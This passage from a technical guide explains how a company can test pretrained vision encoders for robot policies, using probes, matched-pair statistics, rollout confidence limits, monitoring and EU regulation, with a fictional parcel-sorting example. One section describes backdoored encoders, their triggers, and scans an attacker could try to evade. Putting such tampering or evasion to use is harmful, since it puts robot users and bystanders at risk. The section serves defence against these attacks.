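3. **Swap the encoder.** Replace it with one from a different family, such as DINOv2 for SigLIP, and repeat the previous step. The projector has to be retrained each time.
4. **Vary the robot data.** Return to the original encoder and add recordings with the mug in many positions, removing others so that the total stays the same.

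| Result | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|
| All encoders fail about equally, and more varied recordings solve the problem | Robot data |
| Policies fail when the encoder is free to change, but not when it is frozen or penalised | Damage to the encoder during robot training |
| Policies fail with one encoder, frozen or not, but not with another | The original encoder |
| Policies fail with a frozen encoder, but not with the same encoder fine-tuned | The original encoder, with a fault that robot training can repair |

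The third result comes closest to passing the three-part test of inheritance, provided a separate test of the pretrained encoder, such as a probe, shows the same fault. If a probe on the frozen encoder's patch vectors locates the mug accurately in both positions, the information the policy needs is available, and the fault is probably in a stage after the encoder.

A new encoder may make the whole policy better or worse, so the comparison should use the drop in success rather than the final score. For encoders A and B, the part of the drop that goes with encoder A is

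$$D = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{moved}}) - (B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{moved}})$$

If policy A falls from 90% to 30% and policy B from 80% to 25%, then D = 60 − 55 = 5 points. Policy B does worse in both positions, but the encoder accounts for very little of the failure, so most of it must come from the data or the rest of the policy.

A team needs about 90 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Comparing how much two policies' success rates drop when the scene changes takes roughly twice as many rollouts of each policy in both the original and changed scenes. Two policies trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so teams should train each version several times before attributing a difference to the encoder.

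## Checks to run before an encoder is reused

A company can test a pretrained encoder for most of the faults described in the earlier sections before building a robot on it, even without the publisher's training data. Suppose the company wants a warehouse arm to set aside damaged parcels and must choose between a CLIP-type and a DINOv2-type encoder. The table lists seven checks in the order to run them. A *nuisance* is anything that changes the image but should not change the robot's decision, such as the camera or the lighting. The company's results are fictional and only show how to reason from such tests.

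| Step | Input | Measure | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the origin | Weight files, model cards, licences | What the publisher discloses | Whether to trust the file or replace it |
| 2. List the nuisances | Site visit, training photos | How closely each nuisance goes with damage | What to test first, and which photos to add |
| 3. Probe for each | Photos of the same parcels with one thing changed | Probe accuracy compared with guessing | Which nuisances to watch in later steps |
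| 4. Run matched pairs | The same photos and a small trial classifier | How many answers change | Which encoder to choose |
| 5. Inspect the strongest features | Photos from the site | Each feature's contribution | Which nuisances to add to the list |
| 6. Test the finished policy | Rollouts of the robot | Failures in each condition | Whether to put the robot to work |
| 7. Repeat after any change | Stored photos and reference parcels | Difference from the earlier results | Whether to keep the change |

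### Where the weights and the training data came from

For each encoder, the company records who published the weights and under what licence, what data they trained it on, and whether anyone has trained it further. It also stores a checksum of the weights file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Publishers usually describe their training data without releasing it. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) lists about 400 million images selected by OpenAI for CLIP and about 142 million from an internal collection for DINOv2. Model cards, the short documents released with the weights, add warnings. OpenAI's card for CLIP lists every deployed use as out of scope, because performance varies so much that each task needs its own tests. It also reports differences by race and gender in how CLIP labels people. Meta's card for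 DINOv2 reports a bias towards richer households and Western countries. Neither card gives results for compression or camera type, so a company reusing either encoder has to test their effects itself.

The company has downloaded the DINOv2-type encoder from Meta, and the checksum matches. Its copy of the CLIP-type encoder comes from a stranger who fine-tuned it and left no notes about the data. The company replaces it with OpenAI's original, which is easier than showing that the copy is safe. A matching checksum shows that nobody has altered the file since it was published, but it doesn't show what the encoder learned before then.

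### Nuisances, probes and matched pairs

The company's staff visit the warehouse and list four nuisances: camera type, JPEG quality, "fragile" stickers and evening lighting. They use Cramér's V to measure how strongly each is associated with damage in the training photos. Camera type has a V of 0.9 because most photos of damaged parcels came from phones. After staff take more photos, phone photos make up 60% of those showing damaged parcels and 40% of those showing intact ones, which lowers V to 0.2. Stickers appear on 40% of damaged parcels and 10% of intact ones (V = 0.35). A visit cannot reveal nuisances that arise later, such as low winter sun through a loading door.

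For the probes, staff photograph 600 parcels in the usual condition (fixed camera, JPEG quality 95, no sticker, daytime) and again with one thing changed. They train each probe to identify the change on 300 parcels and test it on the other 300, so it cannot succeed by memorizing parcels. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) similarly compares moments from the same task and time step, so that a probe for success cannot use either as a shortcut.

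If the policy will use a separate vector for each image patch, the probes should too. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders by training the same type of policy on each. Replacing DINOv2's patch vectors with their average lowered success on simulated kitchen tasks from 32.28% to 9.94%.

For the matched pairs, the company trains a small classifier on each frozen encoder to separate damaged parcels from intact ones. It then compares the classifier's predictions for the two photos of each test parcel. The table shows how many of the 300 predictions went from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, when one thing changed.

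| Change | CLIP-type: probe | CLIP-type: right to wrong, wrong to right | DINOv2-type: probe | DINOv2-type: right to wrong, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone instead of fixed camera | 93% | 24, 6 | 81% | 9, 5 |
| JPEG quality 75 instead of 95 | 88% | 5, 4 | 69% | 3, 4 |
| Sticker added | 99% | 31, 4 | 96% | 6, 5 |
| Evening lighting | 98% | 8, 7 | 99% | 21, 6 |

Guessing would give the probes 50%. To find out whether a change really lowers accuracy, the company uses McNemar's test, which ignores the parcels whose answers stayed equally right or wrong. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went the other way, then

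$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For the CLIP-type encoder and stickers, the test statistic is 27²/35 = 20.8. If there were no real effect, the statistic for a single test would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. The company makes eight comparisons, so it applies the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to about 7.5. Three results exceed it: stickers (20.8) and camera type (10.8) for the CLIP-type encoder, and evening lighting (8.3) for the DINOv2-type encoder.

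The company chooses the DINOv2-type encoder because it can control its own lamps but not the stickers that customers put on parcels. It also adds evening photos to the training data. McNemar's test can miss changes that cancel out. For example, evening lighting changed 15 of the CLIP-type encoder's 300 answers, but the number of correct answers fell by only one. The pairs also change one thing at a time, so they miss problems that occur only when two things change together.

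### Why a successful probe is not yet a fault

The CLIP-type encoder records the lighting clearly enough for a probe to be right 98% of the time, yet the lighting barely affects the classifier's accuracy. To see why, suppose a classifier gives an embedding e the score w·e, and evening lighting moves the embedding a distance δ in the direction v. The score then changes by

$$\Delta = \delta\,(w \cdot v)$$

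If a hidden feature shifts the encoder's output by δ along a direction v, a probe can detect it whenever δ is large compared with the other variation along v. The feature affects a classifier with weights w only if w·v is not zero. For example, with v = (0, 1) and δ = 3, the score of a classifier with weights (2, 0) doesn't change, while the score of one with weights (2, 0.5) changes by 1.5.

An encoder can also rely on a feature that a probe fails to detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the objects' vectors, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The company therefore ran matched pairs for all four nuisances, including those on which a probe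 did less well.

In language models, the features a good probe relies on can differ from those that most affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked a language model's features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truthfulness, and again by their effect on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features found in both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features found only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

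*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found a closer connection in robot models, which tended to carry out instructions successfully more often when a probe could accurately locate the requested object. The paper notes that this does not establish a cause.

A more direct test removes the direction a probe found and checks whether the output changes, as Grant and colleagues did with probes for robot actions. If v has length 1, the altered embedding is

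$$e' = e - (v \cdot e)\,v$$

Removing the component of e = (1, 3) along v = (0, 1) leaves (1, 0). The classifier with weights (2, 0) still gives a score of 2, while the score from the one with weights (2, 0.5) falls from 3.5 to 2. Later training can bring an unused feature into use, so the company should keep its probe results for comparison.

### Inspecting the strongest features

The first four steps cover only nuisances that someone listed. To look for others, the company runs a sparse autoencoder on its photos of damaged parcels and inspects the features that contribute most to the classifier's answer. With both encoders, one of these features responds to brown tape. Staff had taped up many of the damaged parcels before photographing them.

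To confirm that the tape affects the classifier, the company tapes 300 intact parcels. With the CLIP-type encoder, the classifier marks 41 of them as damaged, up from 9 before taping. With the DINOv2-type encoder, it marks 38, up from 8. Switching between these encoders would therefore not solve the problem, so the company adds photos of taped, intact parcels to the training set. An inventory that finds no suspicious features does not prove that the encoder has none.

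### Testing the finished policy

The company will probably fine-tune its encoder, since freezing can make a policy much less successful. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that freezing DINOv2 lowered the success rate on LIBERO from 97.0% to 77.2%. The company should repeat the probes and matched pairs on the fine-tuned weights. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on simulated two-arm tasks, all five policies improved, but probes found the objects' positions less accurately in four of the encoders.

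Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap between the candidates. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, frozen CLIP had success rates of 11.44% and 21.33% on two sets of simulated tasks, compared with 32.28% and 49.39% for frozen DINOv2. DINOv2 also did better than CLIP in three tasks on a real robot. But *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that CLIP did much worse than DINOv2 when both were frozen and about equally well when both were fine-tuned. If the company had rejected the CLIP-type encoder only for its overall success rate, it would have needed to compare fine-tuned versions first.

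Rollouts should include combinations that never occurred in training, like the swapped viewpoints in the DILL experiments. In the warehouse, this could be an intact parcel with a sticker in the evening. The company also probes the vectors that reach the part of the policy that generates movements. Kim and colleagues did this for viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise, and found that DILL brought probe accuracy closer to chance.

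The robot makes no wrong placement in 300 rollouts. What this allows the company to conclude depends on how it ran them.

### What 300 rollouts without a failure can show

If each rollout fails with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance exactly 5%:

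$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026) puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at 13.9% after 20 rollouts without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 300, the limit is 0.99%. A single failure in those 300 would raise it to 1.6%, and bringing it back below 1% would take 473 rollouts in total with no more than one failure. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

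The limit holds only for the conditions tested, so if all 300 rollouts took place in the daytime, it doesn't apply to the evening. If the company divided the rollouts equally among four conditions (day or evening, with or without a sticker), each condition had 75, and its limit is 3.9%. To get below 1% in every condition, the company would need about 1,200 rollouts in total without a failure.

The rollouts also have to be independent. When a robot works through a series of jobs without a reset, each job depends on what earlier ones left behind, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that treating such jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. A common correction for n jobs in runs of m jobs each is

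$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same run. For 30 runs of 10 jobs and ρ = 0.2, the 300 jobs count as about 107, and the limit rises to 2.8%. The company cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it is safer to reset the robot and change the parcel every time. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the number that matters for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects. Handling ten parcels 30 times each would tell the company little about the next thousand.

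Comparing two policies takes fewer rollouts if both face the same starting scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes 57 matched pairs, compared with about 90 rollouts of each policy without matching. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that with ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30 points either way. With 100 trials, it extends about 10 points.

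A sequential test, which lets the team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number, particularly when evaluators score partial progress on a task. The team has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping an ordinary test when the result looks good makes false findings more likely.

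### Repeating the tests after a change

After the robot starts work, a software update changes how the computer resizes camera images. The company runs 300 stored photos through the old and new versions. The average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is 0.93, and 14 of the classifier's answers change, 12 of them from right to wrong. The company goes back to the old resizing code.

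Whether the decisions stay the same matters more than how similar the embeddings are, because a small change in an embedding can alter a decision while a large one may be harmless. Stored photos are not enough to test a new camera, so the company keeps reference parcels to photograph again. New encoder weights require repeating every check from the first step onward. None of these tests would catch a gradual change between updates, such as dust building up on the lens.

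### Encoders tampered with on purpose

An attacker can also plant a *backdoor* in an encoder. The tampered encoder behaves normally on most images, but gives any image containing a particular trigger an embedding that the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because their images don't contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends scanning the encoder as well as the finished classifier, because one tampered encoder can affect many tasks.

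Some scans check an encoder for backdoors before anyone uses it. DECREE, described in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), searches for a pattern that would give many different images nearly the same embedding. This normally takes a large pattern in a clean encoder, so an unusually small one suggests a backdoor. DECREE classified every encoder correctly in 14 of 18 test settings.

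CLIP-type models also have a text encoder, which needs its own scan. The scan in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for an artificial word vector that makes the vectors for all the other words in a sentence unusually alike. It takes about five minutes per model and achieved an F1 score of 89.90% on 3,600 tampered and clean models. This scan matters for a robot that uses CLIP to match written requests to objects, but not for the parcel arm, which uses only an image encoder.

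A scan that scores well on a test with equal numbers of clean and tampered encoders can still give mostly false warnings in practice. Suppose 1 in 100 downloaded encoders is tampered with, and a scan catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 encoders, it flags 9 of the 10 that are tampered with and 99 of the 990 that are clean, so only 1 warning in 12 is correct. Wang and colleagues found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them, and had to add a filter to distinguish them from planted backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also reports unintentional backdoors in web data that nobody had poisoned.

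Other detectors check each image while the system runs. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks more and more of an image and records how its embedding changes. The embedding of a clean image changes gradually, while that of an image with a trigger hardly changes until the mask covers enough of the trigger, and then it jumps. The table shows the share of images with a trigger that each of three detectors caught, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

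| Tampered encoder | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.3%, 22.7% | 89.0%, 18.5% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 74.7%, 25.1% | 69.9%, 20.9% | 82.8%, 19.2% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 63.1%, 31.8% | 70.2%, 25.3% | 93.1%, 28.4% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 83.0%, 26.8% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 95.8%, 25.8% |
| CLIP inside LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0%, 27.5% | 7.0%, 29.7% | 97.0%, 23.8% |

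BackdoorIDS catches the most triggers, but its false alarms make it impractical for a busy robot. With CLIP's vision transformer, it would raise about 2,600 false alarms per 10,000 clean images. Checking each image also takes about 0.2 seconds with that encoder and 3.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5. The method stopped working for CLIP's vision transformer at JPEG qualities below 40.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, on the same image. Large encoders trained separately tend to organise images in similar ways, so an unusual disagreement may indicate tampering. The paper reports substantial improvements against more than ten kinds of attack. But the method cannot detect a fault that all the encoders share, and encoders that haven't been tampered with can also disagree, as the CLIP-blind pairs showed.

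No scan can prove that an encoder is clean, since each one searches for a particular sign of tampering and an attacker who knows the method can try to avoid leaving that sign. For most companies, getting the original file from a publisher they trust is cheaper and more reliable than scanning. A scan is most useful when the only available encoder comes from an unknown source.

### Would end-to-end tests be enough?

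Tests of the finished robot are indispensable because they include every component and measure what the company cares about. But real rollouts are a slow substitute for encoder checks. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports two to six minutes per trial, so 300 trials would take 10 to 30 hours.

The parcel company's four nuisances have 16 combinations if each has two settings. Running 300 rollouts of each, or 4,800 in total, would take 160 to 480 hours. If the earlier checks show that only stickers and lighting need thorough testing, four combinations remain, which take 40 to 120 hours. The photos for those checks take about seven hours at ten seconds each. The saving depends on the checks being right, so the company should also run some rollouts with random combinations of all four nuisances.

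End-to-end results can also hide the reason for success. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Beyond End-Task Success*, studied robots that choose a stored experience to reuse in a new scene, using image similarity computed by encoders such as CLIP. They ran every stored experience in every scene and measured how well each worked. A single experience, chosen with hindsight and reused everywhere, achieved 30% to 58% of the possible improvement over random choice. With ten or more stored experiences, the visual methods chose one experience 1.5 to 3 times as often as the ideal method did. Their success therefore depended largely on how good that experience was, and a high score did not show that the encoder had matched the scenes well.

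Quick measurements cannot replace rollouts. Liang and colleagues found almost no connection between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and its policy's success on the kitchen tasks (rank correlation 0.07). One of the best predictors was how accurately a small network could work out the robot's movement from two frames. On the two-arm tasks, the top five encoders on this measure included one whose success rate was within 0.45 points of the best, but on the kitchen tasks, choosing encoders this way did worse than choosing at random.

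End-to-end tests under deliberately varied conditions may be enough for a robot that works in one unchanging place and can do little damage. The encoder checks are more worthwhile when a company plans to reuse the encoder in several robots, when conditions vary widely, or when a mistake could injure someone.

### Monitoring during operation

Monitoring can catch failures in conditions that nobody tested. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the objects a policy attends to with those it attended to in successful runs. In simulation, it stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The failures in this test came from rewording the instructions, so the results may not apply to a new camera or unusual lighting.

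Tests on real robots have been smaller. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a monitor that uses internal features of π0.5 to detect failures. On a task with a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Half of its correct alarms came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six at the second cup. It missed all four at the first cup because those runs ended before the robot reached any stage that the monitor had learned to recognise.

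A failure monitor with a good average score may still not be usable as an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. It separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.972. On clean images, the same monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. When the images were shifted instead of partly covered, the area under the curve fell to 0.689. The 0.972 may also be too high, because the training and test runs began from the same scenes.

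An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond sensibly. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by returning a simulated robot to its state at the moment of the alarm and comparing the consequences of different responses, including whether the robot could still have completed the task.

Monitors of this kind would also miss many of the parcel arm's likely errors. If the arm mistakes a sticker for damage, it will put an intact parcel in the wrong bin, and its movements may look normal. The company should therefore have staff check a random sample of sorted parcels every week and compare error rates across stickers, cameras and times of day.

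### What the law and industry standards require

In the European Union, a robot maker's duties depend largely on whether the AI is a *safety component*. Under the current definition, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), a safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, AI that only improves efficiency or convenience generally does not qualify. AI that chooses a bin for a parcel would probably not qualify, but AI that stops a robot arm when a person comes close would. If a company uses the same encoder for both tasks, it should test the encoder to the stricter standard.

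The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed both the deadlines and the law that applies to robots.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices |
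| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and technical documentation. Under the AI Act, that documentation must describe any pretrained models from other companies and how the maker used or modified them. The first of the seven steps would largely cover this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that harmonised AI standards for machinery do not yet exist, but manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime.

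The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The regulation does not define this term, according to the testing company Intertek (2025), so it is unclear whether it covers an encoder that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that anyone who substantially modifies a machine will have to assess the risk. New encoder weights could plausibly count as such a modification if they affect safety.

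These laws do little to help a robot maker get information from the encoder's publisher. Article 25 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers that cover the information and technical access the makers need, and the Omnibus added fines for violations. But the article exempts most suppliers of free and open-source components, and it is not among the rules that the Commission must carry over to machinery. The publisher of an open encoder may therefore owe no information to a company that builds a robot on it, though the company remains responsible for the robot's safety.

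Carmakers have separate guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring in operation. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary standard that ISO reviews within three years, and it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Carmakers that follow it are expected to support their safety claims with evidence, which is harder to provide for an encoder whose training data they cannot examine. Tests on the encoder and on the finished vehicle can supply some of that evidence.
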